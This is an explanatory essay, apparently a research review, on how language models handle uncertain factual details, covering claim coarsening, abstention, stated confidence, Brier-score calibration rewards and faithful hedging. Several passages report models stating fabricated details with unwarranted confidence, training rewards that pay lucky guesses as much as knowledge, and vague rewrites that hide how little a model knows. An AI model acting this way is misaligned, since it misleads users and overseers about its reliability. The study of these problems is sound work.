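Their method starts with 100 answers to the same question from Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, groups the answers that mean the same thing. The method takes the most common answer and adds the others in order of similarity, which produces a series of growing sets. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because neighbouring years are easier to describe in one phrase.

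GPT-4o then writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it. If the question is which US city is the largest, and the set contains New York and Los Angeles but not Chicago, the claim might be "a coastal city". Jiang and colleagues had to present the set as the beliefs of someone who might be mistaken. Otherwise, GPT-4o often ignored the answers it identified as false, and the claim no longer reflected the smaller model's answers.

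The last step is to decide how many of the 100 answers the claim must cover. Jiang and colleagues test each possible number on questions with known answers and keep the numbers for which the data rule out an error rate above a chosen limit. This guarantees, with high probability, that the average error rate on similar questions will stay below the limit. They use this procedure, called Learn-Then-Test, because it still works if a claim written to cover more answers is more likely to be wrong than one written to cover fewer, which can happen when a language model writes the claims.

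For Halloran, about 90 of 100 answers would fall in 1931 and about 98 in the 1930s. If the tests showed that a claim must cover 80 answers, "in 1931" would be enough. If the claim had to cover 95, it would need to be something like "in the 1930s". The method can also produce ranges other than whole years or decades, so with a requirement of 60 it might give "between February and September 1931". The tests are necessary because the required number may not match the resulting accuracy. If a model's answers often agree on something false, claims that cover 80 of them may be true much less than 80% of the time.

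Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. On both, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer and stayed within the guarantee. They also compared the method with abstention based on the same 100 answers. Vaguer claims did much better than abstention on SimpleQA, where the small model was rarely confident enough to answer, and improved accuracy more steadily on both sets.

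With vague enough claims, Llama 3 8B was right more often on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% of the questions right when it has to give the exact answer. The smaller model did better because it made easier claims, not because it knew more. In the preprint, Jiang and colleagues set limits on the error rate for SimpleQA of 55% to 95%, so even the strictest limit guaranteed only that at least 45% of the claims would be right.

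A vaguer claim can still be wrong. When asked a SimpleQA question about where Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered "Kiev", which was wrong. The next version, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong. The claim became true only after the method dropped "central or eastern", which left little more information than that Litman was born in an important Ukrainian city.

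The preprint's marking instructions count even very vague claims as correct, such as "Something" when the answer is "Lion", or "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that the method works, so Jiang and colleagues also measured how much information the claims carried. The amount of information fell gradually as the claims covered more answers. When they simply told Llama to make its claims vaguer, it often went straight to claims with almost no information.

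One author also checked by hand whether the claims matched the sets they were meant to describe. Across 53 examples, precision was 0.81 and recall 0.91, so the claims usually matched, but not always.

### Training a model to rewrite its claims

Drawing 100 answers and processing them with a second model takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 3,770 examples produced by the full method, to rewrite a claim in one step. Its instructions specify how confident it should be in the new claim, on a scale from "would guess" to "certain". The researchers tested it on single claims from biographies, although its training examples came from SimpleQA and Natural Questions. Accuracy rose with the requested level of confidence. The original Llama model didn't follow the same instructions consistently.

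Some of the rewrites do what the view recommends. The fine-tuned model left the date of the founding of the United States, 4 July 1776, unchanged at every confidence level shown in the preprint. It kept "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" as a guess, and when it had to be somewhat confident, it changed the date to "in the year 1994". At the next level, however, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which is not useful. It also replaced the number of one-day internationals a cricketer had played, 10, with "a positive integer".

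In another case, it rewrote a birth date of 12 May 1954 as "the 12th of a month in 1954". This is less specific than the full date, but a model that doesn't know the month is unlikely to know the day. The model has to remove the part it is unsure about, not just make the claim vaguer.

### When the question asks for the exact detail

The main objection is that a less precise reply may not answer a precise question. If a user asks for the day Halloran was born and the model gives only the year, it may seem to have misread the question.

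The philosopher Paul Grice described the same problem in ordinary conversation. He argued that people expect each other to give as much information as the conversation requires and to say only what they have evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that these expectations can conflict when a speaker lacks the evidence to be as informative as the listener would like. In Grice's example, given in lecture notes from Sacramento State, someone planning a visit asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The listener can infer that the speaker doesn't know the town, because a helpful person who knew it would have named it.

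A user can't draw that inference as safely from a chatbot's reply, since the model might have given only the year to keep its answer short. But the model can say which part it doesn't know, as in "She was born in 1931, but I don't know the day." This avoids the objection because the reply answers the question about the day honestly and also gives the year. It also fits Chow's rule if the rule applies to the day and the year separately.

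This view still differs from the first on whether the model should offer information that the user didn't ask for. Offering the year carries a 10% risk of error that a plain "I don't know" avoids, but for most purposes the year seems worth that risk. If a mistake would be serious enough to call for 95% confidence, the model can offer the decade instead.

The experiments provide little evidence on this point. GRANOLA-EQ contains narrow questions such as "Where was she born?", which a coarser reply still answers. SimpleQA includes questions that ask for a specific level of detail, but Jiang and colleagues' marking instructions accept "2004" when a question asks for both the month and the year. Neither study tested having the model also say which detail is missing, or asked people whether they found the coarser answers useful.

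## Adjusting precision claim by claim in answers to broad questions

Suppose the user says "Tell me about Ines Halloran's life" instead of asking when she was born. The model must then choose which facts to include and how precisely to state each one. If it abstained from the whole answer because it was unsure of her birthday, it would also withhold her profession and her year of birth. The answer loses little by leaving out the day, because the user never asked for it. So the objection that a less precise reply doesn't answer the question has some force for pinpoint questions, but mostly doesn't apply to broad ones.

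A single over-precise detail can still undermine a mostly sound answer. Goren and colleagues give the example of Bard, the chatbot Google introduced in February 2023. In a demonstration, Bard listed discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope and claimed the telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken such pictures almost two decades earlier, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value. Without the words "very first", the claim would have been true and still informative.

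### How errors add up

If each of n claims has the same probability e of being wrong, and errors are independent, so that one wrong claim makes the others no more or less likely to be wrong, then

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − e)^n.

| Error rate per claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

In tests by Goren and colleagues, biographies written by five models contained 50 claims on average, and answers on other subjects contained 61. A 50-claim answer would need an error rate of about 0.2% per claim to have a 90% chance of containing no errors.

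The formula helps explain why a new model's error rate can fall more per claim than per answer. On prompts for which users had reported factual errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026). The formula gives a similar pattern for a 20-claim answer, where cutting the error rate per claim by a third, from 5% to 3.35%, lowers the chance of at least one error by only 23%, from 64% to 49%.

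Independence is an approximation, though. If the model confuses Halloran with another botanist, it may get her birthplace, university and employer wrong together. Errors are then concentrated in fewer answers, so more answers are error-free than the formula predicts. Without assuming independence, an answer with 50 claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, could have anything from a 1% to a 50% chance of containing an error.

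OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, may reflect such bunching of errors. For o3, an earlier reasoning model, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and the average response contained 7.7 correct claims, which implies about nine claims in total. If errors were independent, about 70% of responses of that length would contain at least one. OpenAI found a major error in 22.0% of responses, but that figure excludes minor errors, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from bunching.

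An early error can also cause later ones, because a model generates each new sentence from the text it has written so far. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models this for multi-step reasoning, giving the error rate at step t as about q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the error rate when all earlier steps are correct and c is the strength of the effect. If q were 1% and c were 0.02, the error rate would reach about 2.6% by the 50th step. Those values are invented, since the paper doesn't fit the formula to data.

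It is also unrealistic to give every claim the same error rate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small fraction of tokens carry most of the risk of error, and the same is probably true of claims. Suppose that 45 of the 50 claims in a biography have an error rate of 0.1%, and the other five, perhaps exact dates and figures, have an error rate of 20%. The chance that the whole biography is correct is 0.999^45 × 0.8^5, or about 31%. The model could raise this to about 86% by replacing only the five doubtful claims with coarser ones that are each 98% likely to be true, but it would first have to identify those five, which is difficult.

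### Selective Abstraction

Goren and colleagues call their method for doing this Selective Abstraction. The same model carries out every step, in separate calls:

1. **Generate.** The model answers the question as usual.
2. **Split.** It breaks the answer into atomic claims. A sentence giving Amelia Earhart's nationality, profession and date of birth, for example, becomes three claims.
3. **Score.** It gives every claim on the list a confidence from 0 to 100.
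4. **Write a ladder.** For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions. Each one generalises the detail the model is least sure of, by as little as possible, and must follow logically from the one before. The model then scores these versions too, using its confidence in the original claim as a starting point.
5. **Choose.** The method takes the most specific version that scores above the threshold. If no version does, it drops the claim.
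6. **Rebuild.** The model turns the chosen claims into a fluent text without adding any facts.

For Earhart's date of birth, the ladder might look like this, with invented scores:

| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Born on July 24, 1897 | 60 |
| Born in July 1897 | 75 |
| Born in 1897 | 92 |
| Born in the 1890s | 97 |
| Born in the 19th century | 99 |

A threshold of 70 would give July 1897, a threshold of 90 would give 1897, and a threshold of 95 would give the 1890s. Her nationality and profession would stay in the text as long as the model's confidence in them was high enough. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps from such ladders by hand and judged 96.2% of them valid, meaning that the new version was vaguer than the previous one and followed from it.

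### Risk and coverage

An answer can always become safer by becoming emptier, so Goren and colleagues measure two things. Risk is the share of claims for which a fact-checking program finds no support in Wikipedia:

risk = 1 − (supported claims / all claims).

Coverage is the share of the original answer's information that remains. The information in a claim depends on how many things of the same kind it fits:

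information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that kind).

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, while "is a person" is true of everyone listed and scores 0. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim loses all of it. Full coverage isn't the ideal, because the score doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, and removing a false claim lowers coverage as much as removing an equally specific true one.

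A biography of the film director George Cukor shows the trade-off. The model was gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

| Threshold | Risk | Coverage | Cukor's birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 100% | August 4, 1899, in St. Paul, Minnesota |
| 75 | 38% | 68% | The 1890s, in St. Paul, Minnesota |
| 98 | 17% | 18% | The 1890s |

Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold produces a risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve is roughly the average risk across all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

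### How well Selective Abstraction works

Goren and colleagues tested Selective Abstraction on GPT-5.2 and four open models, using 183 requests for biographies from the FactScore benchmark and 76 questions on subjects such as astronomy and biology from the LongFact benchmark. They compared it with seven alternatives. The most informative comparison is with deletion, which removes doubtful claims instead of making them vaguer. Selective Abstraction reduced the area under the curve by an average of 20.68% on FactScore and 13.24% on LongFact compared with deletion.

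The largest percentage reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on FactScore, where the area was already small and fell from 0.116 to 0.075. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model that wrote about Cukor, the area fell from 0.604 to 0.446, a smaller percentage reduction but a much bigger fall in average risk.

The ladder itself adds less. Selective Abstraction's area was on average only 7% to 8% smaller than that of an alternative in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim freely, without a ladder. For gpt-oss-120b on FactScore, Selective Abstraction's area was slightly larger. Much of the benefit seems to come from replacing doubtful claims one at a time.

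The other five alternatives, including DRAG, each produce a single answer instead of a curve. At the same coverage, Selective Abstraction's risk was on average 11 to 20 percentage points lower than theirs on FactScore and 4 to 26 points lower on LongFact. But for GPT-5.2 on LongFact, instructing the model to revise its whole answer worked just as well. Stating the required confidence in the prompt didn't help the two gpt-oss models, whose answers had similar risk and coverage whether the prompt asked for 10%, 50% or 90%.

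Lower risk doesn't always make an answer better. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, compare 100 pairs of original and revised answers without knowing which was which. It chose the revised answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2's answers, however, it chose the original in 12 pairs and the revised answer in three, with five ties. Those original answers contained few errors, so revising them often removed detail without making them noticeably more accurate.

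### Keeping, coarsening or omitting a claim

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer levels of precision. Its method, compositional selective specificity, keeps a claim, replaces it with one less precise version or omits it. A scorer estimates how well the available evidence supports each version, using a language model's judgement and simpler features such as matching words and names, rather than asking the answering model how sure it is. In the paper's example, a draft says that an agreement was signed in Geneva in a particular year. The evidence confirms the place but not the year, so the method drops only the year.

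The method keeps the exact claim if its score passes one threshold. Otherwise it uses the coarse version if that passes a second threshold, and omits the claim if it doesn't. Huang and colleagues set both thresholds using separate questions for which they already know which claims are supported. For each pair of thresholds, they count the unsupported claims that would remain and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate at 95% confidence. With 60 unsupported claims among 1,000, for example, the limit is about 7.4%. They reject any pair with a limit of 10% or more and choose the remaining pair with the highest utility.

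Utility is the average score per claim in the original draft:

- a supported exact claim scores 1
- a supported coarse claim scores 0.6
- an omitted claim scores 0
- an unsupported claim scores −1, whether exact or coarse

For Halloran's birth, the exact date has an expected score of 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. The coarser claim, which gives only the year, has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.44, so it is better than either giving the date or omitting the claim. Under this scoring, a coarse claim is worth including if it is more than 62.5% likely to have support.

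The main test used GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts, which contained 11,705 claims.

| Method | Claims kept | Share with support | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched draft | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Abstaining from whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Deleting doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Back-off with fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Back-off with calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
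| Back-off with perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

Abstaining from whole answers did worst by far. It avoided about 770 unsupported claims but discarded about 3,570 supported ones. The answers were short, with about five claims each, compared with about 52 for GPT-5.2's LongFact answers in Goren and colleagues' tests, though part of the difference may come from how the two methods split text. With longer answers, abstaining because of a single doubtful claim would discard even more supported ones.

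Calibrated back-off scored only 0.011 higher than deletion. The totals imply that it kept about as many exact claims as deletion did and added about 260 coarse ones, or 2% of all the claims. Huang and colleagues chose the weight of 0.6 for a coarse claim and tested no other. With the same selection of claims, the gain on this test would be small at any weight, about 0.005 at a weight of 0.3 and only about 0.02 with full credit for coarse claims.

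Better scoring wouldn't change this much. With perfect knowledge of which claims had support, deletion would reach 0.923 and back-off 0.936. For about 650 of the draft's roughly 900 unsupported claims, the coarse version had no support either, so making the claims one step less precise wouldn't have fixed most of these errors. A ladder with more levels of precision might fix more of them, and a weaker model than GPT-5.4 would leave more room for improvement.

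Badly chosen thresholds can make back-off worse than deletion. The fixed thresholds, 0.78 for exact claims and 0.58 for coarse ones, made about 2,100 claims coarser, most unnecessarily. In three smaller tests of 140 questions each, including one with Claude Sonnet 4.6, calibrating the thresholds raised utility by 0.22 to 0.35.

### Costs and blind spots

Splitting, scoring and rewriting take extra calls to the model. In a test on ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b took 109 seconds to answer with little reasoning and 281 seconds with Selective Abstraction, even though many of the calls ran in parallel. Having the model reason for longer took 231 seconds but lowered risk only from 81% to 79%, while Selective Abstraction with a threshold of 80 lowered risk to 64% and kept 76% of the information.

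For gpt-oss-20b, longer reasoning was at first the better way to reduce risk, cutting it from 92% to 80% in about 89 seconds. Selective Abstraction with a threshold of 20 reached the same risk in 80 seconds but lost 37% of the information. Only higher thresholds reduced risk further than longer reasoning did, and they lost even more detail.

Selective Abstraction leaves confident errors unchanged. In the Cukor biography, the threshold of 75 reduced the date of birth to a decade but left the birthplace as St. Paul, although Cukor was born in New York. It also left an exact date of death in August 1993, ten years after he died. When Goren and colleagues measured gpt-oss-120b's scores on FactScore, a randomly chosen correct claim scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 74% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but many errors still receive high scores.

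The measured improvements also depend on automated checking. Goren and colleagues' fact-checker agreed fairly well with their judgements on 500 claims. About 92% of the claims it marked as supported were correct, and it marked about 90% of the correct claims as supported. But it counts a claim as unsupported if it finds no evidence in Wikipedia. An exact detail is more likely to be missing from Wikipedia than a vague one, so some of the apparent fall in risk may come from making true details vaguer. The estimates of information are rougher still, since scores based on Wikidata's counts came within 0.05 of those from an AI system with web search for only about half of 500 claims.

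Editing claims separately can distort the whole answer. An account of the Ice Bucket Challenge, a fundraising campaign for research into the disease ALS, originally included two sums: $115 million raised in eight weeks and another $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90, the edited version left out the larger sum and kept only the statement that the campaign "generated $2.8 million in the 2010s", which a reader would take for the total.

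Vagueness can also hide how little a model knows. At the highest threshold, the Cukor biography still reads smoothly, with lines such as "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult", and readers can't tell from it that 70% of the original claims lacked support. Huang and colleagues warn that back-off could make weak systems look trustworthy. They recommend reporting, alongside accuracy, how much detail an answer keeps and how much of that detail has support. Goren and colleagues recommend telling readers when a system has made claims vaguer, at least where the stakes are high.

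## The view that a model should give the exact answer and say how sure it is

On this view, a model asked for Halloran's day of birth should name a day and say how likely it is to be right, for example "14 March 1931, but I'm only about 15% sure." The user chose that level of precision, so the model should keep to it. A model that answers "1931" or "I don't know" treats a 15% guess as worthless to the user, usually without information about what the user wants it for.

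### What a doubtful answer is good for

A guess can be a useful lead if it is quick to check. Suppose the user can search a register of births that lists them by date. If the model gives only the year, any one day has about a 0.25% chance of being right (0.90/365). The model's best guess at the exact date has a 15% chance, about 60 times as high, and a wrong guess takes the user only a minute to rule out.

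Users also tend to know the stakes better than the model does. Chow's rule needs a penalty for errors, which the model often has to guess. If the model states its confidence, users can apply their own thresholds. A quiz player might use an answer given with 15% confidence, while an engraver would look for a record first. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says that ways to limit the damage from errors include expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions.

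*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the most developed argument for this view. Suppose a calibrated model is 60% sure of each of 100 answers. To avoid the 40 or so errors, it would have to abstain on all 100, and the user would lose about 60 correct answers. If it instead gives all 100 and marks them as uncertain, the user still gets the correct ones.

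When a model abstains if its confidence is low, the share of correct answers it withholds depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this separation, because a model that is right 60% of the time is calibrated even if it gives every answer 60% confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate, in which a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 71% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. When they raised the 71% to 85%, the top of the range they found in published tests, the model still had to withhold about 28%.

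They also argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. Part of their evidence comes from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models attempted nearly all the questions and made many errors, while the more reliable ones declined to answer many. No model combined high coverage with few errors. These results fit their claim, but a comparison of models at one point in time can't show where earlier gains came from. They also present the underlying limit on separating truth from error as a conjecture.

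Yona, Geva and Matias redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning no longer counts as one. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the new definition, since the date in "possibly 14 March 1931" is just as likely to be false as the same date without the warning. The warning helps only if it changes what the user does. Yona et al. compare the model to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. The model's warnings must likewise vary with its confidence, because a doctor who hedged everything would be no help.

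### When the user asks for a guess

The case for an exact answer is strongest when the user has asked for a guess. In an exam that doesn't deduct marks for errors, a student with a 15% chance of answering each of 100 one-mark questions correctly can expect 15 marks from guessing and none from leaving them blank. A model that takes the exam for a user, or plays in a quiz, should therefore guess too. This misleads nobody, because everyone understands that an exam answer may be a guess.

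Whether the model should guess still depends on the scoring rules. If each error costs a quarter of a mark, a guess with a 15% chance of being right loses marks on average, so the model should leave the answer blank unless the user tells it to answer everything.

Models cause problems when they answer in ordinary conversation as if they were taking an exam. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the usual way of training models to reason resembles an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Because the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the model earns as much for a lucky guess as for an answer it knows, and no more for admitting that it doesn't know than for answering wrongly.

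### Numbers, words and lists of candidates

A model can state its confidence as a number, such as "15%". A number is easy to compare with a threshold, but it can look more exact than the estimate behind it.

Words such as "possibly" and "probably" read more naturally than numbers. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) believe such words often work better for users too. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, they trained models to always give an answer and to express their uncertainty in words. But a model may not use the words as people do. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability that went with each phrase in GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions. It was 0.71 for "I think", 0.68 for "almost certain" and 0.65 for "I'm confident". Most English speakers would rank these phrases in the opposite order.

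A model can also list several candidates. Suppose its next best guesses for Halloran are 4 March 1931, at 8%, and 14 May 1931, at 5%. A user who checks all three dates has a 28% chance of finding the right one. A list can convey knowledge that a coarser date can't, for example when the two most likely dates are particular days in different years. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their tests of coarser answers couldn't score replies of the form "either A or B", even when these contained useful information.

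### Why honest confidence can earn the best score

Training a model to state its confidence requires a way to score it. The most obvious method fails because it can reward a model for understating its confidence. It counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the penalty is the gap between that number and the stated confidence. If the answer "14 March" has a 15% chance of being correct, a model that states 15% has an expected penalty of 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.255, while a model that states 0% has an expected penalty of only 0.15.

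The Brier score squares the gap. If p is the true probability of being right and q is the stated confidence, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The model can't change the first term by stating a different confidence. The second term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. For 14 March 1931, where p is 0.15, the penalties are:

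| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.150 |
| 15% | 0.128 |
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0.690 |

Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. A model could give a date that it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty at all. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding 1 point for a correct answer:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − Brier penalty.

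If the model states its true confidence, p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The best guess at Halloran's birthday gets 0.0225 on average, while a deliberately wrong date gets at most 0. Since p² rises with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving its most probable answer and stating its true confidence.

The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, cannot replace the Brier score here because its penalty has no upper limit. Under that rule, the honest guess at Halloran's birthday would have an expected reward of about −0.27, so the model would score better by giving an answer certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence.

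Under the Brier version, a guess given with honest confidence never earns less on average than no answer, so a model has no reason to abstain unless training also rewards abstention. The reward keeps the model at the precision the user chose only if the grader requires that precision. If the grader accepted the year alone as correct, "1931" would earn 0.81 on average, far more than the full date.

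### Training with a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the evidence was often incomplete. The model reasoned about the question, gave an answer, considered how uncertain it was, then stated its confidence. For comparison, they trained another copy with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

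The table shows accuracy and calibration error. To calculate calibration error, the researchers group answers by stated confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
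| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the calibration reward was almost as accurate as the one trained with the ordinary reward, and its confidence matched its accuracy far more closely. The reward mattered more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues had the calibration-reward model skip that reasoning, its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Adding the reasoning to the ordinary-reward model reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

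The improvement carried over less well to unfamiliar questions, where the error was still large, at 0.21. On those questions, the model's confidences in different answers often added up to more than 100%, which is inconsistent when only one answer can be right. Good calibration also didn't mean that confidence reliably separated correct answers from wrong ones. Even on HotpotQA, a random correct answer had a higher confidence than a random wrong one only 69% of the time.

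In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. This is Damani and colleagues' formula in another form. Across five sets of factual questions, calibration error fell from 0.357 to 0.036, and accuracy rose from 24.5% to 27.4%. The share of wrong answers given with a confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. The gap in confidence between correct and wrong answers also grew, which suggests that the model did more than lower all its scores. Lowering them all would have been enough to avoid most overconfident errors, because the model is wrong so often.

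A simpler method, asking the untrained model whether its answer was true, cut the share of wrong answers with high confidence to 39.7% but left calibration error at 0.340. Another, training on examples with suitable confidence scores, reduced overconfidence almost as much as the reward did but made the answers less accurate.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a warning marker while it was still reasoning. A correct answer scored 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one, while a wrong answer scored −2 without a marker and 0 with one. Under this scoring, adding the marker raises the expected score when the model is less than about 57% sure. The warning can prompt a search before the model settles on an answer, but stated confidence was slightly better for deciding when to search. A system that used stated confidence searched on 48% of questions and got 41.6% right, compared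 with 28.4% for one that searched every time.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, again using the Brier score as a reward.

### Matching the wording to the confidence

A model may estimate its own uncertainty reasonably well and still sound certain. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines faithful uncertainty as a match between a model's confidence in a claim and how decisively it words the claim. An answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two. If the model states "14 March 1931" without a hedge and its confidence is 0.15, the wording has a decisiveness of 1 and the answer scores 0.15. If readers rated the decisiveness of a hedged version at 0.25, that version would score 0.90.

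Researchers usually measure the model's confidence here by how often its repeated answers agree, so a model that gives the same false date every time counts as faithful when it sounds certain. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness in 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without special instructions, the models' average scores were about 0.5 or lower. The measure gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5. Many answers contained no hedges, even when the model was very unsure.

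Simply asking the models to express uncertainty helped somewhat. MetaFaith adds instructions that describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging phrases. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple request and 0.75 with MetaFaith. The example phrases alone raised the score to about 0.69, so they account for most of the gain. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

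Training can improve faithfulness more than instructions do. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues split the problem into two stages in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). In the first, the model gives each sentence a confidence score and earns a reward if the score matches the agreement among its sampled answers. It also predicts how well its scores will match, and training gives extra weight to good responses whose prediction was accurate. In the second stage, another model turns the scores into suitable hedges, so a developer can change the style without retraining.

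The first stage used only 2,000 questions from PopQA, but the results carried over to nine other question sets. Average faithfulness rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, and the second stage kept nearly all of the gain. The much larger GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with MetaFaith instructions. Although the small models expressed their uncertainty better, they were still wrong more often, with accuracies of 41% and 57%, compared with 69% for GPT-5.

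### Showing which part is in doubt

The main objection, from Ellinger and Groh, is that "probably" doesn't show which part of a date is in doubt. Their example is "probably March 10, 1879" for Einstein's birth, where the month and year are right and only the day is wrong.

A percentage doesn't solve this. A second model might also give 14 March 1931 a probability of 15%, but be only 20% sure that Halloran was born in 1931. Both models would answer "14 March 1931, 15% sure", although the first has good information about the year and the second has very little.

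Kalai and colleagues are concerned about users who ignore warnings, and this problem may be worse with exact dates. "14 March" sounds as if it was taken from a record, so it may persuade people even when it is hedged. This is plausible because Tversky and Kahneman found that people can judge a more specific description more likely than a general one, though they didn't study hedged answers. Hedges do seem to have some effect. Liu, Yona and colleagues cite earlier studies in which expressions of uncertainty made users more cautious.

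The best reply to both problems is to combine hedging with different levels of precision. Ellinger and Groh suggest this themselves as a direction for research. For Halloran, the model could write:

"I'm about 90% sure she was born in 1931. My best guess for the exact date is 14 March 1931, but I'm only about 15% sure of it, so I'd check a birth record before relying on it."

The user gets the year, a full date to look up first, and a separate confidence for each. The 15% is the chance that the whole date is right, including the year, so if a record confirmed the year, the chance would rise to about 17% (0.15/0.90).

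Answers that say how sure the model is take longer to read, and some users prefer decisive ones. Yona, Geva and Matias respond that a long answer needs to flag only the doubtful details, such as a particular date. A biography of Halloran could state her profession plainly and mark only her birthday as uncertain.

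## What tests show about broad, narrow and pinpoint questions

All three views respond to the same worry, that a request for an exact detail leads a model to invent one. How often this happens depends on how often the model answers at all and how often those answers are wrong:

fabrications per question = share of questions answered × error rate among the answers.

A coarser answer is at least as likely to be true as a finer one that implies it, so the error rate of a model's best answers stays the same or rises as questions get more specific. But the model may also answer fewer of them. Suppose a user asks about 100 botanists whom the model knows as well as it knows Halloran. If it answers every question, it gives about 10 wrong answers when asked for the year and about 85 when asked for the day. If it declines 90 of the questions about the day, it gives only eight or nine wrong answers,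 fewer than for the year. Whether pinpoint questions lead to more fabrication than coarser ones therefore depends on how often the model declines to answer.

### Outlines and details

*HalluHard* gives evidence that models get details wrong more often than outlines. Its conversations open with 950 questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, and another language model writes two follow-ups to each. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looks up each source, reads it where possible, and checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim.

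For the research questions, the failure rates were:

| Model | Reference failed | Content failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

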